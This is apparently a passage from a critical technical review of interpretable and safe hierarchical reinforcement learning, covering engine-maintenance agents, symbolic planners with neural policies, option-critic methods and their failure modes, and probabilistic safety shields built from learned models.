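Training identifies the hidden states only by number, so analysts have to give them meanings. Abbas and colleagues began with FD003, in which some engines fail through wear in the fan and others through wear in the high-pressure compressor. They decoded each engine's sequence of states and looked at the last one. Every engine ended in either state 9 or state 14, which suggested that each of these states corresponded to one fault. On FD001, which has a single kind of fault, all engines ended in the same state.

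To match faults to states, they trained a second model to predict the hidden state from the sensor readings and scored each sensor's importance. The table gives the scores for the four sensors they used in the interpretation.

| Sensor | State 9 | State 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass ratio (air around the core relative to air through it) | 4.0 | −3.6 |
| Engine pressure ratio | 0.5 | 19.7 |
| Pressure at the compressor outlet | −12.5 | 4.2 |
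| Fuel flow relative to compressor pressure | −12.7 | 4.0 |

They selected the sensors with the highest scores. For state 9 this was the bypass ratio, which they linked to the fan. For state 14 it was the other three, which they linked to the compressor. They rightly called the results hypotheses, because the data do not record which engine had which fault, so nobody could calculate how often the labels were correct.

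The scores for state 9 could also mean that it is the compressor fault and state 14 the fan fault. The scores largest in magnitude for state 9 are the negative ones for the two compressor measurements. Abbas and colleagues do not name the kind of model that produced the scores, but in a linear model a negative score means that a low reading is evidence for the state. Low pressure at the compressor outlet would then be much stronger evidence for state 9 than a high bypass ratio, and a worn compressor would probably deliver less pressure. All engines in FD001 share one known fault, so Abbas and colleagues could have checked this reading by comparing the sensor scores of the FD001 end state with those of states 9 and 14 to see which it resembled.

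A mistake of this kind would matter in a workshop, where a mechanic who reads "fan degradation" will inspect the fan first. It would not change SRLA's decisions, because the agent only has to identify both states as near the end of an engine's life. Good maintenance results are therefore no evidence that the fault names are right.

DS01 does record each engine's true health, and Abbas and colleagues used it to match states to stages of wear. States 0 to 2 correspond to normal operation, 2 to 4 to a potential fault, 4 to 6 to a progressing failure, 6 to 7 to the loss of function and 7 to failure. The order is encouraging because the model found it without labels. But states 2, 4, 6 and 7 each belong to two stages, so an operator who sees state 4 cannot tell whether a fault is only possible or already getting worse. Abbas and colleagues matched the states by comparing plotted curves, and they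 don't report how often the state agreed with the recorded health.

Abbas and colleagues chose the number of states based on performance. On FD001, they tried 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 states with a network that received the state probabilities as input. They kept 15 because the agent then replaced engines 6.8 cycles before failure on average, compared with 20 to 45 cycles for the other settings. This procedure does not favour states that correspond to separate physical conditions, and a different number would have given analysts a different set of states to name.

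### Counting the cycles that remain

The same model can estimate an engine's remaining life. If an engine stays in a worn state with probability 0.95 per cycle and otherwise moves to a near-failure state, it spends $1/0.05 = 20$ cycles in the worn state on average.

Abbas and colleagues estimated an engine's remaining life by simulation. Their algorithm decodes the states up to the present, selects the most probable next state, draws artificial sensor readings for that state and adds them to the record. It repeats these steps until it reaches a failure state, counts the cycles, and averages the count over 100 runs. A crew could use this estimate without knowing what the hidden states mean.

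However, the algorithm as they describe it may not give a count of 20. The most probable next state in the example is always "worn", since 0.95 is greater than 0.05, so the simulated engine moves on only when the artificial readings happen to look like those of a later state. Sampling the next state from the transition probabilities would avoid this problem. The count also stops when the engine enters a near-failure state, although engines can fly several more cycles in that state. Abbas and colleagues plotted the estimates over an engine's life but reported no average error, so it is hard to tell how much either problem matters.

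### Results with six operating conditions

FD002 was the main test of performance. Abbas and colleagues compared SRLA with four simpler systems of their own and with a 2020 method by Skordilis and Moghaddass, which uses a particle filter. A particle filter keeps many guesses about the engine's hidden wear and gives more weight to those that fit the readings. The cost ratio in the table is the cost of replacing every engine one cycle before failure, divided by the cost the system incurred, so 1 is perfect. The last column shows which systems Abbas and colleagues marked as offering interpretations.

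| System | Cost ratio | Engines that failed | Average cycles left at replacement | Interpretations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: network with sensor data | 0.30 | 20% | 5.9 | No |
| 2: network with sensor data and operating conditions | 0.09 | 90% | 2.6 | No |
| 3: network with HMM state probabilities | 0.09 | 100% | 0.0 | Yes |
| 4: network with IOHMM state probabilities | 0.83 | 0% | 23.0 | Yes |
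| Particle filter and network | 0.96 | 0% | Not reported | No |
| SRLA | 0.94 | 0% | 6.4 | Yes |

SRLA came close to the particle-filter method but did not beat it. The comparison is approximate because Skordilis and Moghaddass picked their 80 training and 20 test engines at random from the 260 in the dataset, and Abbas and colleagues could not reproduce the selection. They therefore compared ratios.

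Every engine failed under System 3, even though its row has a "Yes" for interpretations. The same design had no failures on FD001, which has a single operating condition. With six conditions, changes in altitude or throttle probably affected the sensor readings more than wear did, so the hidden states may have grouped flights by operating condition rather than by wear. An analyst could still have decoded these states, ranked their sensors and named them, so a readable state label does not imply a good decision.

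The "No" for the particle filter is also questionable, because the filter estimates a hidden level of degradation too. The column records whether a system came with labelled states, and Abbas and colleagues did not measure how well anyone understood those states. They reported no state labels for FD002. The fault names come from FD003 and the stages of wear from DS01, so they did not show useful labels and good replacement decisions on the same engines.

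Systems 3 and 4 would have been easier to explain than SRLA in one respect, because their networks receive only state probabilities, so a log of those probabilities contains everything that influenced the decision. SRLA's network uses the raw sensor data. This probably helped it replace engines an average of 6.4 cycles before failure, compared with 23.0 for System 4, but its decisions can now depend on details that the hidden state leaves out, so the hidden state may not fully explain them.

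On FD002, where the operating conditions actually vary, the system whose network received them as input lost 90% of its engines, and the one without them lost 20%. This contradicts what Abbas and colleagues concluded from the earlier tuning on FD001. They found that adding the conditions reduced the cost slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49, and concluded that this information helps. The tables give one figure per system with no spread across training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

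### BC-SRLA: starting from an expert's policy

Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher (2023), in *Hierarchical Framework for Interpretable and Probabilistic Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, turned the engine system into a general design for safety-critical industries. They named it BC-SRLA, where BC stands for behavioural cloning. In behavioural cloning, a network learns to imitate an expert, who may be a person or a conventional controller. Training reduces the squared difference between the network's action $a^A$ and the expert's action $a^E$ in the same state:

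$$\mathcal{L}_{BC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^A(s) - a^E\right)^2$$

The network then improves on this copied policy by trial and error. Because it starts near behaviour that already works, it should make fewer dangerous experiments. As in SRLA, the network is active only in abnormal or near-failure conditions. Conventional decision-making continues alongside it as a fallback for situations the network was not trained on.

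The 2023 design also automates some of the labelling. After the network has learned to imitate the expert, it estimates the expected return from each situation, and the design labels hidden states with low expected returns as abnormal. Analysts no longer have to search for the states in which engines end. But the label doesn't identify the physical cause, and finding it still requires the sensor scores and someone who knows the machine.

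The paper does not show what cloning contributes. It does not compare training with and without a cloned policy, its results for FD002 are identical to those from 2022, and the row for the new method is still called SRLA. A journal version later appeared in *Data & Knowledge Engineering*.

"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than it does for shields with computed risks, because failure is only penalized in the reward, like a crash in the car example. In a test of System 2 on FD001, 45% of the engines failed when the additional failure cost was 25, and none failed when it was 1,000. With the lower value, replacing an engine at time $t$ costs $100/t$ and letting it fail at the end of its life $T$ costs $125/T$, so replacement costs more until 80% of the engine's life is over. Abbas and colleagues chose 1,000 because they considered early replacement preferable to failure, but this penalty does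 not limit the probability of failure to any set level.

A test without failures does not establish such a limit either. If FD002 was split like FD001, with 20% of the engines held out for testing, then 52 of its 260 engines were tested. Zero failures among 52 engines is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to about 5.6%.

The design also depends heavily on the upper level. Abbas and colleagues assume that the probabilistic model "is trained perfectly" and passes exact state information to the agent. If the model misses the onset of failure, the network never becomes active, and the engine system's default action is to hold. The engine then flies until it fails, while the displayed state remains reassuring. It would be safer to send the engine for inspection by default whenever no hidden state fits the readings well, though this would cost more.

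### From engines to chemical plants

*Specialized Deep Residual Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning-Based Controller* (Abbas, Chasparis and Kelleher, 2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, applies the idea to the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 controls. A conventional controller runs the plant at all times. When the IOHMM detects an abnormal state, the network adds a correction to the controller's output.

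This makes the network's influence easier to see than in the engine system. An operator can read how far the network moved the valve, and the correction is zero whenever the plant is in a normal state. The operator still can't see why the correction was 5 points. Abbas and colleagues compare their approach to options, with the hidden state determining where the specialised behaviour may start. The comparison is helpful, but the upper level is a fixed rule based on an inferred state and does not learn to choose among options as a high-level policy does.

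Neither engine paper reports a test with mechanics or other users. In a later study of a different system, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), 47 participants handled alarms in a simulated formaldehyde plant. All participants had the written procedures on screen. One group also had a panel that gave the root cause of a predicted failure, a short version of the procedure and a recommended control setting. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed and participants had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand.

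The upper level in this system was an influence diagram, a model of causes, decisions and their values that experts had built from the plant's physical equations, so its variables had meanings from the start. It also restricted what the opaque network could recommend, which the hidden states in the engine system do not do. If the diagram gave a range of 4 to 5 for a setting, the panel would show the network's proposal if it was 4.6, but only the range if it was 5.3. The researchers used an HMM for a different purpose, to predict from the control-room logs whether the operator was about to fail.

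Abbas and colleagues report that the support helped participants make decisions, lowered their perceived workload and improved their situational awareness in the scenarios they tested. One performance measure was how far a participant's setting was from the network's recommendation, which assumes that the recommendation is correct. They defend the measure on the grounds that larger departures were associated with worse outcomes. The panel showed both the cause of the problem and instructions for solving it, so comparing the groups cannot separate the benefit of understanding the plant from the benefit of being told which setting to use.

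## Subtasks with names and subtasks the agent discovers

Designers of hierarchical agents can name the subtasks and train the agent to carry them out, or they can let the agent learn its own subtasks from reward and then try to work out what each one does. The second approach resembles the engine system, where analysts trained the model and then looked for the meaning of its numbered states.

### A planner that orders named subtasks

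*SDRL* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) combines a symbolic planner with neural networks in a method called symbolic deep reinforcement learning. The planner puts subtasks in order, a controller trains a policy for each subtask, and a meta-controller scores the subtasks by how reliably the agent completes them and how much reward they bring.

The main test was the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player climbs down ladders to fetch a key, which earns 100 points, and then returns to open a door for another 300. This takes more than 200 individual actions, and an ordinary deep Q-network often scores zero.

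Experts describe the room using six locations, whether the player holds the key, and rules for how movement changes these facts. A separate program locates the player and the objects in the image and works out which facts are true. A subtask is a change from one description to another, such as "from the lower left ladder to the key". It is an option that may start wherever the first description holds and ends when the second does. Its inner policy is a neural network that receives a reward when the second description becomes true.

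The meta-controller tracks how often each subtask succeeded over the last 100 episodes and heavily penalises any that succeeded less than 90% of the time. The planner uses these scores to look for a better plan than the previous one and stops when it cannot find one.

The experts' description produced 13 subtasks. The agent learned ten and used seven in its final plan, all with a success rate of 100%. In this plan, the agent goes from the middle platform to the lower right ladder, the lower left ladder and the key, then back the same way and on to the door. The agent reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million samples. A hierarchical deep Q-network with subtasks defined by objects could not do so reliably after 2.5 million.

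The plan is informative because the agent follows the same list that a person reads. The success rates also explain some of the planner's choices. For example, the subtask of going straight from the lower right ladder to the key was too hard to learn, so the plan leaves it out.

A plan can be readable and still not be what the operator wants. In another test, a taxi earned 10 points for collecting a coupon and 50 for delivering a passenger, but the value of a delivery fell by five points with each new task. From the eighth task, when a delivery was worth 15 points, the best policy was to collect the coupon and leave the passenger behind, and SDRL switched to it. An earlier method with delivery as a fixed goal did not switch. SDRL's planner searches only for plans with more reward, so the experts' rules limit what the taxi can do but do not require it to deliver anyone. An operator could at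 least see the change by reading the new plan.

### Learning how subtasks change the world

Experts have to tell SDRL's planner what each subtask requires and what it changes. In *Interpretable Model-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning using Inductive Logic Programming* (Xu and Fekri, 2021), the agent learns these rules. Experts still supply the vocabulary, a set of true-or-false statements such as "a red lock separates rooms 2 and 3". Inductive logic programming then searches for rules that fit the successful attempts and exclude the failed ones.

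One test has 16 rooms with red and green keys and locks. This is one of the learned rules:

$$\text{ReachRoom}(Y) \leftarrow \text{CurAct}(X,Y),\ \text{Lock}(X,Y,C),\ \text{hasKeyColor}(C)$$

It means that a robot trying to go from room $X$ to room $Y$ will arrive if a lock of colour $C$ separates the rooms and the robot has the key of that colour.

The search begins with the most general rule, that a robot trying to go from $X$ to $Y$ always arrives. When the robot fails to get through a wall, the program adds a condition to the rule, such as a corridor between the rooms. When the robot later succeeds by opening a lock, the corridor rule does not explain its success, so the program creates another rule. Training adjusts a weight for each candidate rule to select those that best fit the robot's experience.

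The high-level agent trains on the learned rules as well as in the real environment, so it needs less data. Xu and Fekri report that it was about 40% more sample-efficient than a regular hierarchical agent and 30% more than SDRL. They removed the expert knowledge of transitions from SDRL for this comparison, so the result does not show that learned rules outperform expert-written rules. In a second environment, a robot had to visit coloured circles in an order it did not know. It learned, for example, that it could visit yellow only after red. It trained about 40% faster than the hierarchical baseline.

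People can check rules like these for gaps. The robot can hold only one key at a time, but the published rules leave out what happens to the first key when the robot picks up a second. Someone who relied on the rules might send the robot to collect both keys and expect it to open both locks.

The rules form a readable dynamics model at the level of subtasks. They show which rooms the robot can reach, but the robot chooses among them by Q-learning, so the rules do not explain why it went to one before another. Xu and Fekri consider interpretability "automatically given" because the rules are readable, and measured only sample efficiency and generalisation.

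### Labels written by a language model

More recent work uses language models to describe options. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), the agent explores at random until a symbolic fact changes and then trains an option to cause the same change. A language model labels the option.

In an office test, four numbers represent whether the agent has coffee, has mail, has delivered coffee and has delivered mail. If an option changes them from (1,0,0,0) to (0,0,1,0), the model labels it "act(coffee, office)". The agent stores reliable options in a library and reuses one when a new option receives the same label. In Montezuma's Revenge, the model gave the same label to moving from the right ladder to the middle ladder with and without the key, so the agent did not have to learn the movement twice.

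The model labels an option from the states before and after it and has no access to the option's inner policy. In the office test, the prompt also explains the four numbers and lists three permitted starting points and three permitted end points, so the model chooses among nine combinations. The labels are easier to read than the numbers but contain little new information.

A label based on an option's start and end can also hide whether the option was safe. Suppose the symbolic facts about the car and the fallen tree record only whether the car is moving. An option that starts with a moving car and ends with a stationary one would probably get the label "stop", whether the car braked in time or hit the tree.

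This matters more when the agent reuses options in a new place. One version of the office contains plants that the agent must avoid, and another adds a printer. A route to the coffee learned in the first office might run into the printer in the second, but it would still have the same label.

Yao and colleagues handle such changes separately. The user writes a warning about plants and printers, and the language model extracts the two objects. Whenever the agent touches one of them, the system penalises it and ends the episode. The user can check the extracted list against the original warning, which makes this the easiest part of the system to verify.

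The system responds only after a violation, unlike a shield. When Yao and colleagues added a forbidden stone to Montezuma's Revenge, the violation rate rose over the first 0.7 million samples and did not fall to zero until 1.5 million. In the office, agents that had already learned the simpler delivery tasks committed fewer violations than those that started from scratch.

### Nested moves on a frozen lake

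In *Multi-layer Abstraction for Nested Generation of Options (MANGO) in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Arcudi, Sartor and colleagues (2025) stack several levels of options. They tested MANGO on a frozen lake of 16 × 16 cells, where the agent must reach a gift without falling into a hole. The designers group the cells into blocks of 2 × 2, then 4 × 4, and so on. At each level, an option moves the agent up, down, left or right to the next block, using options from the level below.

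A user could therefore read that the agent is stepping left to get to the next 2 × 2 block up, as part of moving right to the next 4 × 4 block. Arcudi and colleagues argue that users can follow which goal influences the agent at every step and that this transparency is valuable in safety-critical settings, but they did not test the claim with users.

The names describe the agent's behavior only partially. "Right" identifies the next block but not the route, and any of the 16 cells in a 4 × 4 block may be a hole. Each level also has a "task action", whose policy optimizes for the ordinary reward and has no fixed direction. While it is active, the log shows only that the agent is working on its task.

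The agent trains the lowest level first and then freezes it. If that level has not learned to avoid holes, its errors spread to the levels above, and the log can show a sensible series of moves between blocks until the agent falls in. With careful tuning, the agent solved the task almost every time. It reached a high success rate earlier than ordinary Q-learning but took longer to plateau.

### Options learned from reward

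All of these methods need someone to supply locations, statements or blocks. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2016) introduced a method that needs only the number of options. It uses the reward for the whole task to learn each option's policy and termination condition, as well as the policy that chooses among the options.

The "critic" estimates three values. $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$ is the expected return from running option $\omega$ in state $s$, $V_\Omega(s)$ is the expected return from choosing an option afresh, and $Q_U(s,\omega,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ while $\omega$ is running. When the agent arrives in state $s'$, the option ends with probability $\beta_\omega(s')$. The value of arriving there is therefore

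$$U(\omega,s') = \big(1-\beta_\omega(s')\big)\,Q_\Omega(s',\omega) + \beta_\omega(s')\,V_\Omega(s')$$

Suppose that in some state, continuing the current option is worth 6, ending it and choosing again is worth 8, and the option ends with probability 0.25. The value of arriving in that state is then $0.75 \times 6 + 0.25 \times 8 = 6.5$. Raising the probability of ending to 0.5 increases this value to 7, so training should make the option more likely to end there.

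Bacon and colleagues derive how the return changes with the parameters $\theta$ of the inner policies and $\vartheta$ of the termination conditions. These gradients lead to two updates:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha_\theta\, Q_U(s,\omega,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\omega(a \mid s)$$

for the inner policy of the running option, and

$$\Delta\vartheta = -\alpha_\vartheta\, \big[Q_\Omega(s',\omega) - V_\Omega(s')\big]\, \nabla_\vartheta\, \beta_\omega(s')$$

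for its termination condition. Here $\Delta$ is the change in the parameters, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to them, and $\alpha_\theta$ and $\alpha_\vartheta$ set the size of each update. The first update makes actions with a high return more likely. The second makes the option less likely to end where continuing is better than choosing afresh, and more likely to end where it is worse. The bracketed difference is called the option's advantage.

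Both updates train each option only on its contribution to the whole task, because the return includes everything that happens after the option ends. Neither update gives an option a goal of its own, so a person has to infer the option's purpose by watching it.

The subtasks an agent discovers sometimes make sense to people. In the grid of four rooms used by Sutton and colleagues, the learned options ended mostly near the doorways, although nobody had marked them as useful. When the goal moved after 1,000 episodes, the agent recovered faster than agents without options. In the submarine game Seaquest, an agent with two options used one for sequences that included moving up and the other for sequences that included moving down. Bacon and colleagues found this solution easy to interpret. A viewer could name the options "up" and "down" but would not know whether the submarine was rising for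 air or to avoid an enemy.

### How options collapse

If the agent always chooses the option with the highest value, the termination update can raise the probability that an option ends but never lower it. This is because $V_\Omega(s)$ is then the largest of the values $Q_\Omega(s,\omega)$, so the advantage of the running option is never positive. Bacon and colleagues acknowledge that options tend to shrink over time, since single actions are enough to solve any MDP. In their Atari experiments, they added 0.01 to the advantage so that an option would continue if its value was within 0.01 of the highest.

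*Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) describes two further failures. One option may learn the whole task and dominate the others, or several options may become very similar. The paper links dominance to the termination rule, which can suppress an option that looks worse before the agent has explored it properly.

Each failure makes a log of options less useful. If options last one step, the log is as long as a list of actions. If one option runs for the whole episode, the log has a single entry. If two options are nearly identical, the log shows a switch where the behaviour did not change. An agent with any of these problems can still earn a high return, so a high return does not rule them out.

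*Attention Option-Critic* (2022) adds an attention mechanism to the options to try to prevent collapse. It reports that the resulting options are more interpretable, but the evidence is qualitative.

### What a discovered option contains

The original option-critic agent reached its goal faster when it had more options, which may have been because it had discovered useful subtasks. In *When Do Options Help?*, Liu and Jing (2026) tested this explanation in the four-rooms grid. The grid has only 103 cells besides the goal, so they could calculate the optimal actions in each cell and compare them with what each option does there.

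In a typical option, the inner policy had settled on a suboptimal action in about 60% of cells. Liu and Jing call this policy necrosis. The original settings make the inner policy extremely sensitive to small differences in value. If all four actions start at 25% probability, an estimated advantage of 0.008 raises one of them to more than 70%. The agent then rarely tries the others, so it does not discover its mistake.

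Each option failed in about 60% of cells, however many options there were. But the chance that every option failed in the same cell fell from 59% with one option to 4% with eight, so the high-level policy with eight options usually had at least one that worked.

Liu and Jing also trained agents that had to choose a new option after every step. The table gives the expected number of steps to the goal, with a maximum of 1,000. The agents in the last column also took a random action 10% of the time during training.

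| Options | Learned termination | New choice every step | New choice every step, with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 962.5 | 963.2 | 36.5 |
| 2 | 821.4 | 822.3 | 45.2 |
| 4 | 377.2 | 384.4 | 55.1 |
| 8 | 117.4 | 122.5 | 85.0 |

Extra options helped just as much when they were limited to one step. An agent with one option and enough exploration did better than an agent with eight options and too little exploration, and once the agents explored, adding options made them slower. So in this environment, a better score with more options is not evidence that the agent has divided its task into meaningful parts.

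The result also affects how people name options. An analyst who sees the agent use an option near a doorway might call it "go to the doorway". The name may be accurate in the cells where the high-level policy chooses the option, but the same option could move the agent into a wall elsewhere. If retraining changed the high-level policy, the name could become wrong even though the option had not changed.

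These measurements come from a small grid and the original settings. Better exploration also helped in versions with neural networks, but learned termination had inconsistent effects there. Nobody yet knows how common policy necrosis is in larger tasks, because the test for it requires knowing the optimal actions.

### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, add a penalty for unpredictable outcomes to the option-critic method. They use the temporal-difference error $\delta$, the gap between the return the critic expected and its new estimate after seeing the reward and the next state. The agent maximises

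$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,\omega_0) - \psi\,\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]\,\big]$$

where $\psi$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\delta$ is the error for the first state and option of the episode. The penalty changes the inner policies but not the termination update.

They tested this in four rooms with a patch of ice. Each step onto the ice brings a random reward between −15 and 15. The average is zero, as on the normal floor, so an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid the ice and takes the shortest path across it. The reward's variance is 75, so with $\psi = 0.05$ the penalty for a first step onto the ice is about 3.75 points, compared with a reward of 50 for reaching the goal. The agent with the penalty went around the ice, and its returns varied less. Each episode starts in a random cell, which probably explains why a penalty on the first step was enough to change the whole route.

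Jain and colleagues also tested the method on three Atari games. The table shows average scores over 100 games.

| Penalty $\psi$ | Ms. Pac-Man | Amidar | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

In each game, the agent did better with some level of penalty than with none, but the best level varied, and too strong a penalty ruined the agent's performance in Q*bert. The best penalty in Q*bert improved the score by about 760 points, which is small compared with standard deviations of several thousand.

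Jain and colleagues claim that designing hierarchical agents for safety also "brings better understanding" of their decisions, and that learning safe options makes behaviour more transparent. Their evidence is a set of drawings of the agents' paths, with a colour for each option. In the drawings, one agent avoids the ice and the other crosses it. Both paths are equally easy to see, and "it takes the shortest route" explains the second at least as simply as "it avoids the ice" explains the first. The colours show when an agent switches options but not what each option is for.

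A weaker version of the claim, that an agent whose outcomes vary less is easier to predict, is plausible. Jain and colleagues could have tested this by showing people several paths and asking them to draw the agent's route from a new starting cell, but they report no such test.

The word "safe" could also mislead a reader, because here it describes an option with consistent results, which may all be bad. The penalty applies to unexpected gains as much as to unexpected losses. If the agent lost exactly five points every time it crossed the ice, the critic would learn to predict the loss and the penalty would disappear. Only the ordinary reward would then discourage the agent from crossing.

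### Does a hierarchy explain the agent?

The argument that hierarchical agents are interpretable assumes that people know what each subtask does. If so, a list of subtasks would explain the agent's behaviour in far fewer entries than a list of actions. SDRL comes closest to supporting this argument, with seven named subtasks in place of more than 200 actions.

However, a subtask can keep its name after the agent can no longer perform it. In SDRL, the success rate for moving from the lower right ladder to the left of a rotating skull reached 90%, then fell back to zero because training was unstable. The meta-controller detected the failure because it kept measuring whether the subtask ended where it should, and the planner dropped the subtask.

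Such success rates are the best measured evidence in favour of named subtasks, because they show how often a subtask's result matches its name. A discovered option has no stated destination to compare its result with. However, a plan that chains several subtasks can fail often even when each subtask usually succeeds. If seven subtasks each succeed 90% of the time, independently of one another, the whole plan succeeds only $0.9^7$, or about 48%, of the time. SDRL's final plan avoided this problem because all seven subtasks had reached 100%.

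A success rate also measures only whether the agent completes a subtask, not how. The inner policy is still a neural network that takes the screen as input and selects actions, such as jumping. If the player dies on the way to the key, the plan shows which subtask failed but not why. An engineer can then examine that subtask's policy instead of the whole agent.

For the same reason, a safe plan can still be executed unsafely. SDRL's planning language can forbid a subtask in certain states, such as going to the door without the key. This check applies when the subtask starts, and the network controls every step after that. The option safety estimates in the city simulator cover these steps, but only as a single probability. Designers could also shield individual actions, but they would then need to measure the success rates again, because a blocked action could keep a subtask from finishing.

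Lyu and colleagues call interpretability "a qualitative metric" and support their claim with figures of the learning process, not a user test. The figures show much more about the agent than a list of option numbers would, but they cannot show whether a reader would predict its next move correctly.

### The cost of committing to an option

Long options let an observer predict several steps at once, as when a passenger knows that "cruise" will run until nine cells remain. To encourage longer options, designers often penalize the agent with a deliberation cost whenever an option ends. With a fixed cost $\eta$, training makes an option more likely to continue when its value is less than $\eta$ below the value of choosing again. The agent may therefore keep following an option after a better one becomes available.

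Ammoura, Kayal and Daher (2026), in *Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic*, replace the fixed cost with one that depends on how much the agent would lose by switching:

$$y(s,\omega) = \max\Big\{0,\; Q(s,\omega) - \max_{\omega' \neq \omega} Q(s,\omega')\Big\}$$

Suppose the running option has a value of 10 and the best alternative has a value of 7. The penalty for ending the option is then 3, which encourages the agent to continue. If the goal moves and the running option's value drops to 4, the penalty falls to zero and training favours a switch. With a fixed penalty of 4, training would still favour the running option, because its value is only 3 below the alternative's.

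The agent has to learn this cost as a separate target, because if it adjusted the cost to maximise its return, it would set the cost to zero.

Ammoura and colleagues tested the method in Pinball, where the agent guides a ball around obstacles to a goal. They moved the goal after 250 episodes. Over the next ten episodes, the agent succeeded 52% of the time with the new cost and 18% with a fixed one. In four rooms that did not change, every method they compared reached the goal in every evaluation episode, so the drawback of commitment may not appear until something changes. They used ten training runs per method and call their conclusions descriptive.

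Liu and Jing found that the effect of learned termination also depends on the number of options. In their tabular experiments with the original reward, they compared it with choosing an option at every step. Learned termination reduced the number of steps to the goal by 12% to 24% with two options, but increased it by 11% to 37% with eight. They explain that a running option can block the agent from trying others, which matters more when there are more to try.

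An adaptive cost makes it harder to predict from an option's name alone how long the option will last. But a display could show the observer the difference in value as well as the name. In the example, the observer could read a drop from 3 to zero as a sign that the agent may soon switch. The sign would come late if the critic's estimates were slow to adjust after the goal moved.

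## Safety checks on learned and simplified models

A risk estimate is harder to check than a subtask's name, which designers can compare with the state in which the subtask ends. One safe run is consistent with a risk of 3% and with a risk of 30%, so a reader who sees "3%" has to trust the model that produced it. Designers often have to estimate that model from data or simplify it.

### Learning the probabilities while the agent acts

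In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues build a shield knowing which transitions are possible in the environment but not how likely each one is. In the car example, they would know that braking can fail, but not that it fails 10% of the time.

The agent learns by Q-learning while a program counts its transitions. After every 1,000 episodes, the program turns the counts into a new estimate of the MDP, and a model checker computes a new shield from it. The shield allows an action if its estimated risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows those whose estimated risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

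The simplest way to estimate the transitions is to give each one a single probability:

$$\hat T(s,a,s') = \frac{w + D(s,a,s') - 1}{\sum_{t}\big(w + D(s,a,t) - 1\big)}$$

Here $D(s,a,s')$ is the number of times action $a$ led from $s$ to $s'$, and the sum covers all possible next states. The weight $w$ keeps the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 after a few attempts. Brorholt and colleagues set $w$ to 10. Suppose an action has two possible next states, one safe and one an accident. Before the agent has tried the action, the estimated probability of an accident is 9/18, or 50%. After 50 safe attempts, it is 9/68, or about 13%.

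A single probability does not show how much data lies behind it. The default method therefore keeps a lower and an upper bound for each transition, which makes the model an interval MDP. As long as the data agree with the current interval, the upper bound changes as follows:

$$\overline T \leftarrow \frac{\overline n\,\overline T + D(s,a,s')}{\overline n + D(s,a)}$$

$D(s,a)$ is the total number of attempts, and $\overline n$ is the weight given to the old bound, which is 10 in the experiments. If the upper bound on the probability of an accident starts at 1, 50 safe attempts lower it to 10/60, or about 17%. If the data fall outside the interval, a smaller weight of 5 makes the violated bound move faster.

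An interval MDP gives a range for the risk of each action. A robust shield compares the top of that range with the risk limit, while an optimistic shield compares the bottom. If an action's risk lies between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic shield allows it.

### Exploring beyond the shield

A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax the shield. It blocks an unfamiliar action because the action's interval is wide, and the interval stays wide because the agent never tries the action. Brorholt and colleagues therefore have the agent pick at random from all actions, including blocked ones, with probability 0.05 at each step. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had an acceptable route, and in two of the five environments it missed better routes.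 A training log has to mark the random steps, or a reader will mistake them for failures of the shield.

Uneven exploration can also distort the comparison between actions. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the agent finds an imperfect route early and flies it often, which narrows the intervals along it. The route then looks safer than the alternatives, and the shield keeps the agent on it even though a safer one may exist. An explanation from the shield that "this route is safer" would partly reflect how often the agent had flown each route.

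Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. With the default settings, the final policy's probability of an unsafe episode was between 0% and 4.5% in four environments and 8.3% in the aircraft task. The 5% limit applies to each decision, not the whole episode. In the aircraft task, the shield mostly used its fallback rule because no action met the limit.

The benefit was clearest in two environments where risky behaviour earns more reward. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one. Without a shield, it took the risky road and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe, compared with none with the adaptive shield. In the other, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. Without a shield, 99.2% of episodes were unsafe. The adaptive shield reduced this to 3.9%, with an average return of 8.3. A shield computed from the true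 probabilities had a similar share of unsafe episodes, 4.5%, but allowed an average return of 19.9. The agent therefore lost more than half of the achievable return because its model was uncertain.

The settings can matter as much as the data. With a horizon of 75 steps or fewer, the agent with the adaptive shield again took the risky road, and 40.1% of its episodes were again unsafe. An explanation that an action "is safe" should therefore give the number of steps it covers. Each update can also change which actions the shield allows, even if the environment has not changed. In three environments, the agent's return fell after the first update and recovered as the policy adapted.

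### Guarding against a set of models

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) collect data in a simulator before training. They compute an interval for each transition probability so that, with 95% confidence, all the true probabilities lie within their intervals. Their shield then assumes that an adversary picks the worst probabilities within these intervals after each action.

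This shield limits the risk of the whole run. It starts with a risk budget equal to the limit. With each action, the agent outputs a budget for every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice only if the average of these budgets, under the worst-case probabilities, is no larger than the current budget.

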